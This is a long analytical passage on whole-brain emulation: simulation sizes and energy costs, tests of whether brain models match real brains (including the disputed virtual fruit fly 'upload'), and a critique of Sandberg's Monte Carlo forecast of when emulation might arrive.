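Few published simulations include a figure for power use. One exception in the roadmap's survey is a 2007 model by Johansson and Lansner, with 1.6 million neurons and 200 billion synapses. It used 120 kilowatts and ran about 11 times slower than real time, so each simulated second took 1.3 million joules, or 6.7 millionths of a joule per synapse. At the same energy per synapse, simulating a human brain with 260 trillion synapses in real time would take 1.7 gigawatts, about the output of a large power station. A living brain uses about 20 watts. Hardware has become much more efficient since 2007, so the 1.7-gigawatt figure is a baseline for measuring improvement,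 not a forecast.

The electricity cost also depends heavily on how much slower than real time the model runs. Suppose a 30-megawatt machine ran a human-scale model 100 times slower than real time. Each second of simulated activity would take 3 billion joules, or about 830 kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour that is $83, and a full day of simulated activity would cost about $7 million. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre. Joules per synapse per second of simulated activity would be a more useful indicator, because it allows comparisons between models of different sizes.

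### The largest simulations

The table lists the largest runs and some smaller ones for comparison. The 2005 and 2007 figures come from the roadmap, and those for the Digital Brain, a model that was run at Fudan University, come mostly from the 2025 report. The macaque run appears in Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*. Feng and colleagues describe their own run and summarise the mouse run.

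| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion | Simple spiking | 27 processors | 4.2 million |
| Johansson and Lansner, 2007 | 1.6 million | 200 billion | Simple spiking | 512 processors | 11 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Integrate-and-fire, four receptor types | 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs) | 65–119 |
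| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24.2 billion | Point neurons | 32 GPUs | 15 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | No figure in the summary |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not stated |

The record for the largest simulation, measured by neurons or synapses, is more than twenty years old. Eugene Izhikevich's 2005 model had ten times as many synapses as CerebroSim and ran on 27 ordinary processors, but it took 50 days to simulate one second of activity. The Digital Brain simulates a second of activity at least 35,000 times faster, but a chart of neuron counts would show no progress between the two models.

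Dividing the number of synapses by the slowdown gives a fairer measure, roughly the number of synapses the machine could run in real time. This number is about 240 million for the 2005 model, 18 billion for the 2007 model and 400–740 billion for the Digital Brain. A mouse brain has around 220 billion synapses, so the Digital Brain's cluster could in principle run two or three mouse brains of equally simple neurons in real time. This assumes that a smaller model would run proportionally faster, but the links between processors may prevent that. The measure also depends on how often the neurons fire, since each spike requires more computation.

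CerebroSim cannot be placed on this scale because Feng and colleagues do not say how much brain activity they simulated in its main calculation, which took about 2,900 seconds. The slowdown would be 290 if the calculation covered 10 seconds of activity and 29 if it covered 100 seconds. The mouse model is hard to compare because its neurons are biophysical, so each one takes far more computing than an integrate-and-fire neuron.

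Measures of simulation size should also separate projections from completed runs. Golosio and colleagues say their method could reach 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer. Their simulations used up to 1,024 GPUs. To estimate larger sizes, they had a few processors each build their share of a bigger network without running it. This tests whether the network fits in memory, but not how fast it would run. Makers of brain-inspired chips similarly quote capacity, which doesn't show that anyone has a model of that size. Intel's Hala Point system, for example, can hold 1.15 billion neurons.

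### Brain-sized networks with invented wiring

Izhikevich's model fitted on 27 processors because it did not store its connections. The program generated them at random whenever it needed them, which Sandberg and Bostrom thought made the model "rather ill suited for brain emulation". Golosio and colleagues report that the Digital Brain does not store individual synapses either. CerebroSim can also regenerate its synapses from a random seed. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the original.

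Regenerating connections from a seed instead of storing them works only when the wiring is random. A measured connectome has no seed that would reproduce it, and a synapse that changes with learning has to be stored. An emulation would therefore need more memory per synapse than these record simulations used.

CerebroSim uses some data from real brains. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 small blocks, set the number of neurons in each from MRI scans, and estimated how strongly the blocks connect from a second kind of MRI. There are about 400 million pairs of blocks, so the model has at most one estimated connection strength for every 250,000 of its 100 trillion synapses. The program draws the strengths and delays of individual synapses at random. The synapses never change, because Feng and colleagues judged that there was too little evidence to set learning rules for a whole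 brain.

Such a run is an achievement in computing, and it shows that a current machine can handle a network as large as a human brain. But running a network of that size requires no new knowledge of how neurons connect. The whole-brain fly models have only about 1/600,000 as many neurons, but their wiring comes from a map of an actual fly's brain.

Records of simulation size should therefore include the share of synapses copied from a map of one individual. CerebroSim would score zero, and a fly model that used every connection in its map would score 100% of the mapped synapses. The records should also show whether the synapses can change. In May 2026, the Allen Institute's own example of progress on the mouse was a model of 230,000 neurons in one column of the visual cortex, although the Fugaku run had about forty times as many.

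## Testing whether a model is faithful to the brain

Fidelity, or how closely a model matches the real brain, is the only indicator of whether an emulation works, and it is the least developed. Zanichelli and colleagues compared 12 landmark simulations and found strong modelling of connections but little validation of behaviour. They want tests to cover not just how well a model predicts activity, but also how it behaves in a body and responds to controlled disturbances. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, researchers have no consensus on what counts as a "good enough" match.

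The table lists four kinds of test, roughly from the weakest to the strictest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What could pass without emulating the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Predict activity the modellers held back | The model has learned regularities in the recording | A statistical model with no connections between neurons |
| Predict the effect of stimulating or silencing neurons | The model has some of the causes right | A model fitted to the same experiments |
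| Produce behaviour in a simulated body | The model's outputs can guide a body | Almost any network, if the body's own controller is good enough |
| Keep what one animal had learned | The model carries over something from that brain | A model trained on records of that animal's behaviour |

The third test is stricter than the first two only if the brain model produces most of the behavior. The model did not do so in the best-known example so far, a virtual fruit fly shown in 2026.

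### Predicting activity

The largest test of the first kind uses a single zebrafish larva. For *ZAPBench*, Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) recorded 71,721 of its neurons for two hours under nine visual conditions, including flashes, moving patterns and darkness. The apparatus held the fish's head still but left its tail free, and the strength of the fish's swimming controlled how the scene moved.

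A model is given either the last four images of the brain (about 4 seconds) or the last 256 (about 4 minutes), and must predict the brightness of every neuron in the next 32 images (about 30 seconds). In eight of the conditions, modellers train on 70% of the recording, use 10% to choose between versions of the model and test on the last 20%. They use the ninth condition only for testing, to measure how well a model predicts activity in a condition it wasn't trained on. The score is the mean absolute error, the average gap between predicted and actual brightness.

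Lueckmann and colleagues compared their models with two simple rules. One predicts that each neuron's activity will stay at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response at the same point in earlier repeats of the stimulus. Most models beat these rules overall, but when the models were given only four images, 53 of 120 runs beat the second rule at the end of the 30-second forecast.

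With the longer window, four quite different models scored about the same. One of them, Time-Mix, predicts each neuron's activity only from that neuron's own past. It is among the best predictors, but it cannot be reproducing what causes the activity, because no neuron in it affects any other. A good score on this test is therefore very weak evidence of emulation.

Once the wiring diagram of the same fish is finished, modellers could make a better comparison by building one model with the real wiring and another with the same connections shuffled at random. If the first model predicted no better than the second, the real wiring would not have contributed to its score.

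The error measure can also favor a model that predicts no activity. Suppose a neuron is dark 90% of the time and glows with brightness 1 for the other 10%. A model that always predicts darkness has an average error of 0.1. A model that flashes at the right rate but at random moments is wrong whenever only the model or only the neuron is flashing, which gives an average error of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The second model imitates the neuron better but gets a worse score. Lueckmann and colleagues suggest also measuring whether the predicted activity has realistic rhythms and variation.

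No model could reach an error of zero, because brains are noisy and the recording misses chemical signals, smells and sounds that affect the fish. The lowest possible error is unknown, which makes the scores hard to interpret. If a simple rule has an error of 0.10 and a model has 0.08, the model has made two thirds of the possible improvement if the lowest possible error is 0.07, but only a quarter if it is 0.02. Showing a fish the same stimulus twice and measuring the difference between its responses gives a rough estimate of the lowest possible error. The estimate is rough because some of that difference comes from changes in the fish's state, which a good model might predict.

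Worm models are tested over a shorter time step but on many more animals. Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, combined eight datasets from 284 worms, some crawling, some immobilised and some asleep. Their models had to predict each neuron's activity two thirds of a second ahead, and were compared with a baseline that assumed the activity would not change. Only the two recurrent designs, which carry a memory from step to step, beat the baseline, while the transformer, the design behind most language models, did not.

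Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that these worm predictions are useful for about 20 seconds, or 30 steps. Simeon and colleagues say their results fall short of long-range prediction. They also trained on the first half of each worm's recording and tested on the second half, so the scores do not measure how well a model would do on a worm it was not trained on. Most encouragingly, the error kept falling as they added data, at much the same rate whichever laboratory's recordings they used for testing.

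### Why a good fit leaves the causes open

Many different models can fit the same recording. Suppose neuron B receives input from A with strength w and from C with strength v, so that B = wA + vC. If A and C are always equal, the recording determines only the sum w + v, and any values of w and v with that sum fit it perfectly.

| w (A to B) | v (C to B) | B ÷ A in the recording | Change in B when A alone rises by 1 |
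|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

More recording of the same kind would not help. Stimulating A alone gives w directly, and v follows by subtraction.

The problem is worse in a real nervous system. In a noise-free model of this kind, a recording whose activity follows five independent patterns gives five equations for each neuron. A worm neuron that could receive input from any of the 299 others has 299 unknown connection strengths, so 294 of them can vary freely. If a connectome shows that only 20 neurons have synapses onto it, only 15 can vary freely. A connectome therefore greatly narrows the possibilities, although it doesn't show chemical signals that travel outside synapses.

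In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) argue that it is essentially impossible to work out how neurons interact from an animal's behaviour, because many different neuronal properties produce the same behaviour. They think ongoing neural activity is not enough either, and they propose stimulating and recording worm neurons on a very large scale. They estimate that one automated setup running continuously could test about 50,000 worms a year. With one stimulation per worm, that would be enough to stimulate each of 300 neurons about 167 times, or to stimulate each of the 44,850 possible pairs of neurons together about once. Stimulating pairs would begin to show how the neurons' effects combine.

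Stimulation results can also be ambiguous, because they measure one neuron's total effect on another, through both direct and indirect connections. Suppose neuron A excites neuron C with strength 0.5, C excites neuron B with strength 0.6, and A has no direct connection to B. Raising A's activity by 1 then raises B's by 0.3. A modeller who mistook this effect for a direct connection would wrongly expect it to persist when an experimenter silenced C.

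If the network is linear and settles to a steady state, there is a way to separate the routes. Let W be the table of direct strengths and T the table of total effects, including each neuron's effect on itself. Then

T = (I − W)⁻¹, so W = I − T⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The calculation needs every entry of T, which means stimulating and recording every neuron. The worm atlas by Randi and colleagues covers about a quarter of the pairs, so modellers have to fill in the rest with assumptions or with the wiring diagram. Real neurons are also nonlinear, so even a complete table would give only approximate strengths.

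### Predicting the effects of stimulation

The best-known model that makes such predictions is the whole-brain fruit fly model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes it as about 140,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with roughly 50 million synaptic connections. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. The sending neuron's neurotransmitter, which was inferred by software, determines whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

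Shiu and colleagues switched on the model's taste neurons and looked at which other neurons became active. According to a passage of their paper quoted by Futurism, switching on the neurons that sense sugar or water "accurately predicts neurons that respond to tastes and are required for feeding initiation". Experimenters can show that a neuron is required by silencing it in real flies and finding that they no longer start to feed. This is evidence about causes, which ZAPBench does not provide. The result is also more impressive than a similar one from a heavily fitted network, because the model's connection strengths came from the wiring diagram, not from recordings of feeding flies.

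The accuracy figures in circulation are less useful. In announcing the virtual fly in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Eon's chief executive, Andregg (2026), claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Futurism reported that the 2024 model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. Eon's technical post, published two days after Andregg's announcement, gives neither figure. The passage from the paper is about which neurons respond, not how accurately a fly behaves.

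Accuracy also depends on how common a response is. Suppose researchers test 1,000 neurons and 50 respond to sugar. A model that predicts no responses is right about the other 950, so its accuracy is 95%. A second model correctly identifies 40 of the 50 but also flags 40 neurons that do not respond. It is right about 950 neurons (40 + 910), so its accuracy is also 95%. The second model is better, so modellers should publish precision and recall, as the fly-mapping team did for synapses.

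A prediction can also hold when the animal is in one internal state and fail when it is in another. Eon notes that real flies respond differently to the same input depending on hunger, arousal, mating and recent experience, and that the model largely lacks these internal states. A fair test would include flies in several of these states.

### Putting the model in a body

A brain model in a simulated body forms a closed loop, in which the brain moves the body and the movement changes what the brain senses. OpenWorm, an early project to build a digital worm, had good information about the physics of swimming and the properties of the worm's muscles, but little about how its neurons affect one another. Haspel and colleagues call it a massive step in the right direction, but say it lacked the experiments needed for a faithful simulation. Newer closed-loop models such as BAAIWorm also connect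 the worm's neurons to a body and surroundings, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that such models now reproduce basic behaviours.

On 8 March 2026, Andregg announced that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly. In a video the company had released, a virtual fly follows taste cues to a piece of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to NeuroMechFly, an existing physics-simulated fly body with 87 joints. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds, a few of its output neurons send commands to the body, and the body moves for 15 milliseconds.

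In the brain model, two kinds of neuron steer, another sets the forward speed and others trigger grooming or feeding. Controllers trained to imitate real flies turn these commands into movements, so the brain model does not move the legs itself. In a real fly, over 1,000 neurons carry signals down from the brain, and about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord help turn those signals into movement. Eon's post describes most of these limits. It also says that the visual activity in the video is "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little effect on behaviour, and that the team chose the links between brain and body by hand, somewhat arbitrarily.

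*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), a post on the Preserving Hope blog, argues that the main problem is that walking, grooming and feeding are already built into the body. A short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise, walk forward) could replace the brain model, and the video would look much the same. This is a strong objection to the video as evidence, but it does not apply to the earlier tests of the brain model, which were run without a body.

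Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment in *The digital sphinx* (2026). The team connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a fly's body. They kept the network's own settings fixed and used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, to train the layers between the network and the body. The resulting fly walked, although worms have no legs. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that the network controlling the body resembles a fly's brain.

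The experiment also has gaps. The team argues in its preprint that a randomly connected network would do equally well, but a reviewer for *eLife* pointed out that the team had tested neither a random network nor a shuffled connectome. Two reviewers raised the possibility that, because worms crawl rhythmically, their wiring contributed a real rhythm that the trained layers converted into steps. One of them suspected that navigating by sight would be harder to produce with the wrong brain, and asked how the team could have told that its model was meaningless if it had not known from the start.

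Experimenters can partly answer that question with shuffled controls. Suppose a fly model scores 91% on a set of behavioural tests, the same model with shuffled wiring scores 88%, and a simple script scores 85%. Only three of the 91 points then depend on the real wiring. The experimenters should retrain the links to the body for each version so that the comparison is fair.

The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* (2026) reports that Eon also joined its parts with deep reinforcement learning, but Eon's post describes the links as hand-chosen and the walking controllers as trained by imitation. If the post is right, the sphinx did not copy Eon's method, though in both cases a component outside the connectome had learned to walk. Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking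 fly. He also said that without published details, no one could tell whether Eon's model was more accurate than a random network.

### Was the fly "uploaded"?

Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, said he had privately advised Eon not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg replied to critics that uploading has levels. He also said that Eon could not trace the motor neurons because no one had scanned the fly's body. Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded more, telling The Transmitter that the fly was not a full-blown copy and that he might prefer the term "digital twin" or "embodied model".

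*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* answers the point about levels by noting that, if any model with some real wiring is a partial upload, Shiu's model was one before Eon gave it a body. The idea of levels is still reasonable, since Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria are levels too, but anyone who uses it has to state which level they have reached and by what test. Eon's fly is not an individual emulation, because nothing in the demonstration links its behaviour to the particular fly whose brain was mapped. It also lacks the full range of a fly's behaviour. Its brain model is at most a candidate for the minimal brain emulation that Zanichelli and colleagues define.

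Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads, and will ask for comments. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that works on brain emulation, has called for agreed success criteria and validation measures. Ideally, a group with no model of its own would choose the final tests and keep the test data secret until modellers have submitted their predictions.

### Testing for memories

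The strictest test is whether a model retains what a particular animal learned. The virtual fly cannot be used to demonstrate new learning, which Eon lists among the features it largely lacks. Its fixed connections could still preserve a memory formed before the scan, but showing this would require scanning the brain of a fly whose training was known.

In the experiment described earlier, modellers work out which of two odours each of 20 flies had learned to avoid. A reasonable pass mark is 15, because guessing would give 15 or more correct answers about 2% of the time, and 14 or more about 6% of the time. The experimenters should also test the flies just before scanning. If only 16 of the 20 still avoid the odour they were trained to avoid, a faithful set of models should reproduce the four failures as well.

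The ZAPBench fish allows a weaker test. In the first ten minutes, the experimenters changed how far the scene moved for a given effort, and the fish adjusted the strength of its swimming. A model of that fish should adjust in the same way when its simulated surroundings change. But the fish might store such a short-lived adjustment in ongoing neural activity, so passing the test would not show that a model could recover memories stored in synapses.

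### Rating models from 0 to 3

Zanichelli and colleagues rate simulations from 0 to 3 on what they contain and what they can do. They refer to ten dimensions, but their printed scale has eleven columns. The table below applies the scale to Shiu's brain model in Eon's virtual body. These scores are based on Eon's description and are not Zanichelli and colleagues' own ratings.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
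|---|---|---|
| Connectivity accuracy | 3 | Wiring from a complete, proofread connectome |
| Percentage of neurons | 2 | Whole brain, without the nerve cord |
| Cell types | 1 | Excitatory and inhibitory neurons |
| Plasticity | 0 | Connections do not change |
| Neuronal accuracy | 2 | Point neurons |
| Neuromodulation | 0 | Largely missing |
| Temporal resolution | 2 | Individual spikes |
| Behaviour complexity | 1 | Simple responses to stimuli |
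| Personality-defining characteristics | 0 | None represented |
| Familiar and new situations | 1 | Limited behaviour in familiar situations |
| Learning horizon | 0 | No learning |

Some of these scores are debatable. Another rater might give behaviour a 2, the score for simple feedback loops between neural systems. But the model clearly scores well on wiring and zero on everything to do with learning and chemical signals.

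The fly's scores add up to 12 out of 33. A brain-sized network that copies no actual brain and produces no behaviour could score higher. If it had random wiring, several cell types, detailed neurons, changing synapses and several chemical signals, it could get 0 for connectivity, 2 each for neurons, cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation, and 3 each for neuronal accuracy and temporal resolution, for a total of 14.

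The total misleads partly because the steps are unequal. Going from 2 to 3 on the percentage of neurons means adding the nerve cord, which has far fewer neurons than the brain, while going from 0 to 3 on plasticity means working out much of how animals learn. Seven of the eleven columns describe what a model contains rather than what it does. Adding the scores also lets a high score in one column make up for a zero in another, even though a model with fixed connections can't learn, however accurate its wiring is. None of the columns measures how well the model's predictions match a real brain.

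It would be better to publish all eleven scores and compare them with the minimum that a stated goal requires. A zero for plasticity may not matter if the model has to reproduce a few reflexes, but it rules out a model that has to reproduce the full life of a fly. Prediction test results should appear next to the ratings, with the scores of the simple rules and shuffled controls.

### Tests with known answers

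No one has a complete, correct description of a real brain to check a model against. If a reconstructed circuit behaves oddly, the cause could be the scan, the tracing, the neuron model or something no one has thought of. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap therefore proposed testing the methods that turn scans into models on "phantom datasets", artificial data made from simulated tissue whose contents are known.

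Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* puts this idea into practice. The challenge uses software that simulates neuron growth to create virtual tissue with a known function, and then generates the microscope images that such tissue would produce. Entrants have to recover the circuit and its function from the data. The datasets get harder at each level, much as computer vision researchers might start with pictures of single letters and move on to rotated or partly hidden objects.

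The challenge measures structural similarity, dynamic similarity and behavioural success. Even for a tiny circuit, a model can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Suppose two input neurons, A and B, each excite an output neuron. Both also excite a third neuron, which fires only when A and B are active together and then silences the output. The circuit therefore responds when exactly one input is active. An entrant who finds every connection except the one that silences the output has recovered four of the five, or 80% of the structure, but the resulting model also responds when both inputs are active.

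That reconstruction gives the right output for three of the four possible combinations of inputs, or 75%, and fails only when A and B are both active. If the test activated only one input at a time, the reconstruction would score 100%. Dynamic similarity, which compares neurons' activity over time, would help locate the fault by showing that the third neuron fires correctly but has no effect.

Researchers can also use synthetic data to check the test itself. Simeon and colleagues made 200 artificial worms whose neural activity drifted at random, so no method could do better than predicting that the activity would stay the same. If a model had appeared to beat that prediction, it would have meant that the code contained an error or that test data had leaked into training.

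Carboncopies argues that if a method finds a hidden function in virtual tissue, there is much stronger reason to believe its results on real tissue. The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the virtual tissue resembles real tissue. The designers can only include the cells, signals and kinds of damage they know about. If real neurons depend on a protein that the software leaves out, a method could score 100% on the challenge and still fail on a mouse. Entrants might also learn patterns produced by the software that grows the tissue, such as typical branch lengths, and do worse on tissue without those patterns.

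Failure is more informative, because a method that cannot recover a circuit from clean artificial data is unlikely to recover one from a damaged and partly stained brain. The designers could also add a mechanism to some datasets without telling the entrants, such as a chemical signal that travels outside synapses. A method that reported a poor fit on those datasets would be more trustworthy than one that returned the wrong circuit with high confidence.

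## Combining the indicators into a forecast

To emulate a human brain, a project needs enough computing power to run the model, a scanner that can handle the whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a model. None of these makes up for the lack of another, so emulation arrives when the last of them does:

arrival date = max(hardware date, scanning date, neuroscience date).

The last of the three capabilities to arrive is the bottleneck. All three arrival dates are uncertain, so a forecast has to combine three probability distributions, and the combined date is later than the separate dates suggest.

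### Why the combined date is later

Suppose each capability has a 50% chance of being ready by 2050. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are ready is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Counting the recording of brain activity as a fourth requirement would halve that to about 6%.

For the joint chance to reach 50%, each of the three has to be about 79% likely, since 0.79 cubed is about 0.5. If each date follows a normal distribution around 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years, each reaches 79% around 2062. A forecast based on the shared median of 2050 would therefore be about twelve years too early.

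A shared cause raises the joint chance. Suppose a very large research programme is as likely as not. If it goes ahead, each capability has an 80% chance of being ready by 2050, and if it does not, each has a 20% chance. Each is still 50% likely overall, but the joint chance is now

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 26%,

or twice the independent figure. If the three always arrived together, it would be 50%. Separate forecasts for the three capabilities cannot distinguish these cases, so anyone who combines them has to state how far they depend on one another.

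The maximum rule also assumes that people can work on all the requirements at once. If scanning takes 5 years and neuroscience takes 8, both will be finished in 8 years if they run in parallel, but in 13 if the neuroscientists can't start until the scans are done.

### The random draws in the 2014 model

Sandberg applied the maximum rule in a Monte Carlo simulation of 100,000 scenarios. For each scenario, a computer drew a random value for every uncertain quantity and calculated the result.

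| Input | Random draw | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level | Views at the 2007 workshop |
| Computing budget | $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely | Assumption |
| Computing per dollar | An S-shaped curve that eventually levels off | Data published by Koh and Magee in 2006 |
| Research start | Some time in the next 30 years | Assumption |
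| Scanning time | Mean of 10 years, standard deviation of 10 | Comparison with mapping the human genome |
| Neuroscience time | Standard deviation of 30 years | Assumption |

The level of detail determines how much computing the emulation needs, and the intersection method then gives the hardware date. To represent uncertainty about the computing curve, Sandberg drew a random sample of the historical data for each scenario and fitted a new curve to it. The scanning and neuroscience dates both depend on the same research start date, which is the only shared cause in the model.

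The table below shows three invented runs. For simplicity, they replace Sandberg's curves with the price trend between the supercomputers Roadrunner and El Capitan, a tenfold improvement every 6.5 years.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed (FLOP/s) | 10^22 | 10^22 | 10^18 |
| Budget | $1 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Hardware ready | 2067 | 2047 | 2034 |
| Research starts | 2030 | 2030 | 2040 |
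| Scanning ready | 2038 | 2038 | 2052 |
| Neuroscience ready | 2055 | 2055 | 2050 |
| Emulation arrives | 2067 | 2055 | 2052 |
| Bottleneck | Hardware | Neuroscience | Scanning |
| Emulations that $1 million could run on arrival | 1 | 0.02 | 59 |

Runs A and B differ only in budget. The thousandfold larger budget brings the hardware forward by 20 years but the emulation by only 12, because neuroscience then becomes the bottleneck.

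Because every tenfold step in budget is equally likely, half the sampled budgets are below about $32 million, and only 7% reach $600 million, the typical price of a machine like El Capitan. A project to emulate the first human brain would surely spend more than $32 million on computing, so the budget input makes the hardware dates too late.

The scanning draw is wrong in the other direction. Sandberg drew the scanning time from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 10 years, which gives a negative time in about 16% of draws, and removed the minus sign from those. As a result, about a quarter of the scenarios have a working human-brain scanner within five years of the start. The male fruit fly team needed 13 months to image 0.082 mm³, and a human brain is more than ten million times larger. The model also puts no limit on the scanning budget, though Sandberg listed adding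 one as a possible refinement. At the mouse-brain imaging prices discussed earlier, imaging one human brain would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Forecasters have hardly any basis for estimating how long the neuroscience will take. Sandberg points out that they usually estimate a project's length from similar projects, but no one will know which projects are similar until researchers understand the problem much better, and by then the estimate will be of little use.

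### The dates and what they are conditional on

The median arrival date is 2064. Emulation arrives before 2053 in a quarter of the successful scenarios and before 2080 in three quarters. It arrives before 2040 in only 2.4%.

All these figures are conditional on success. In 20% of the scenarios, computing levels off before it becomes cheap enough, and emulation never arrives. The model's unconditional chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and its chance by 2080 is 60%. Interpolating between those dates gives an unconditional median of about 2072.

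Even this assumes that brain emulation is possible in principle. Sandberg left out the chance that brains are not computable or that no scan can capture what matters, because he thought no one could estimate it. Readers can apply their own estimate. For example, someone who gives emulation a 70% chance of being possible would lower the 2064 figure from 40% to 28%.

Sandberg also ran the model with older computing data, which the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001, and with an exponential curve that never levels off.

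| Computing data and curve | Never arrives | 25% | Median | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Magee, levels off | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Nordhaus, levels off | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Plain exponential | None | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

The Nordhaus version is much more pessimistic, even though its median is five years earlier. That median, 2059, covers only the scenarios that succeed, and 51% fail. The unconditional chance of emulation by 2059 is therefore only about 25%, and it never reaches 50%. Anyone who quotes a median from a model like this should quote the failure rate with it.

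Using the exponential curve moves the median 51 years later, nearly twice the gap between the quartiles of the main version, although Sandberg says that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically". The shift is so large because the exponential follows the long-term trend and misses a speed-up after 2000. The price trend since 2008 favours the earlier dates. For a model that needs 10^22 FLOP/s and a budget of $32 million, that trend gives a hardware date of about 2057.

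### The assumed limit on computing

The economist Robin Hanson raised the main objection to the model when Sandberg was still using the Nordhaus data. In that version, the cost of computing levelled off by about 2040 and never fell again. Hanson accepted that physical limits exist and that progress may slow, but he found it very implausible that computing would stop getting cheaper forever while it still cost far more than a biological brain, which nobody has optimised. He also complained that the money available for a project never grows in the model, as if the economy had stopped growing too.

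Budget growth matters little while computing is improving quickly. If budgets grow by 3% a year, they rise about 4.4-fold in 50 years, which brings the hardware date forward by about four years. Budget growth matters much more if computing levels off when the largest budget can buy only a hundredth of the computing required. That scenario never succeeds in Sandberg's model, but with budgets growing by 3% a year, it succeeds about 156 years after computing levels off. Many of the model's "never" scenarios are therefore better read as taking a very long time.

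The data also contain very little information about where the curve levels off. In the main version, the median scenario for 2100 is 7.7 × 10^20 million instructions per second per dollar, with a 90% range from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3.0 × 10^46, a span of 37 orders of magnitude. Extending the trend from El Capitan to 2100 gives a figure roughly half a million times lower than the median. At the top of the range, a dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of matter computing at Bremermann's limit, a physical maximum of about 10^50 bits per second per kilogram that Sandberg cites. A forecaster who rebuilt the model should exclude such curves.

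Sandberg called the model "merely a convolution of given prior distributions", meaning that it combines his own guesses. It is still useful because other people can change a guess and see how the forecast date changes, which they cannot do when an expert gives only a year.

### Which capability arrives last

Hardware is the bottleneck in 56% of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. These percentages must cover only the successful scenarios, because in the Nordhaus version hardware is the bottleneck in 32%, while 51% of all scenarios fail for lack of hardware. In the main version, 20% of scenarios fail for lack of hardware and hardware is the bottleneck in 56% of the other 80%, so it is the limiting factor in about 65% of all scenarios.

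This disagrees with *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, which names a lack of experimental data as the main barrier to better models and explicitly rules out hardware and algorithms. But the two claims are about different times. Today's models of small brains lack data but could run on ordinary computers, while a human emulation decades from now might still have to wait for computing. The 2014 shares are probably wrong as well, because they are based on small hardware budgets, which make hardware arrive too late, and unlimited scanning budgets, which make scanning arrive too early. Correcting both would make scanning the bottleneck more often. The shares are also very sensitive to the inputs. With the Nordhaus data, neuroscience is the bottleneck in 51% of successful scenarios and scanning in 17%.

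The bottleneck affects what the last years before emulation would look like. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals and be waiting for cheaper computers, so governments will have plenty of warning. If neuroscience comes last, a breakthrough could follow a long period of little apparent progress. If scanning comes last, there may be very few scans, and most emulations would be copies of a few people.

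In the model, emulation tends to arrive earlier when scanning or neuroscience is the bottleneck than when hardware is. This is partly an artefact of Sandberg's assumption that serious research would start within 30 years, which loosely limits the scanning and neuroscience dates but not the hardware date.

### Overshoot

Overshoot is the number of emulations that a million dollars of computing could run when the first one becomes possible:

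overshoot = $1 million × computing per dollar on arrival ÷ computing needed.

Sandberg chose a million dollars because he thought an emulation at that price would be roughly competitive with a human worker. If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the project's whole budget buys one emulation, so the overshoot is $1 million divided by the budget. Budgets range from $1 million to $1 billion, so the overshoot ranges from 1 to 0.001.

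If the last requirement to be met is something other than computing, computing keeps getting cheaper during the wait. At a tenfold improvement every 6.5 years, a wait of 20 years multiplies the overshoot by about 1,200. Run C above has an overshoot of 59 because hardware was ready 18 years before the scanner. A project could also use the spare computing to run one emulation faster, until the brain's work cannot be divided among more processors.

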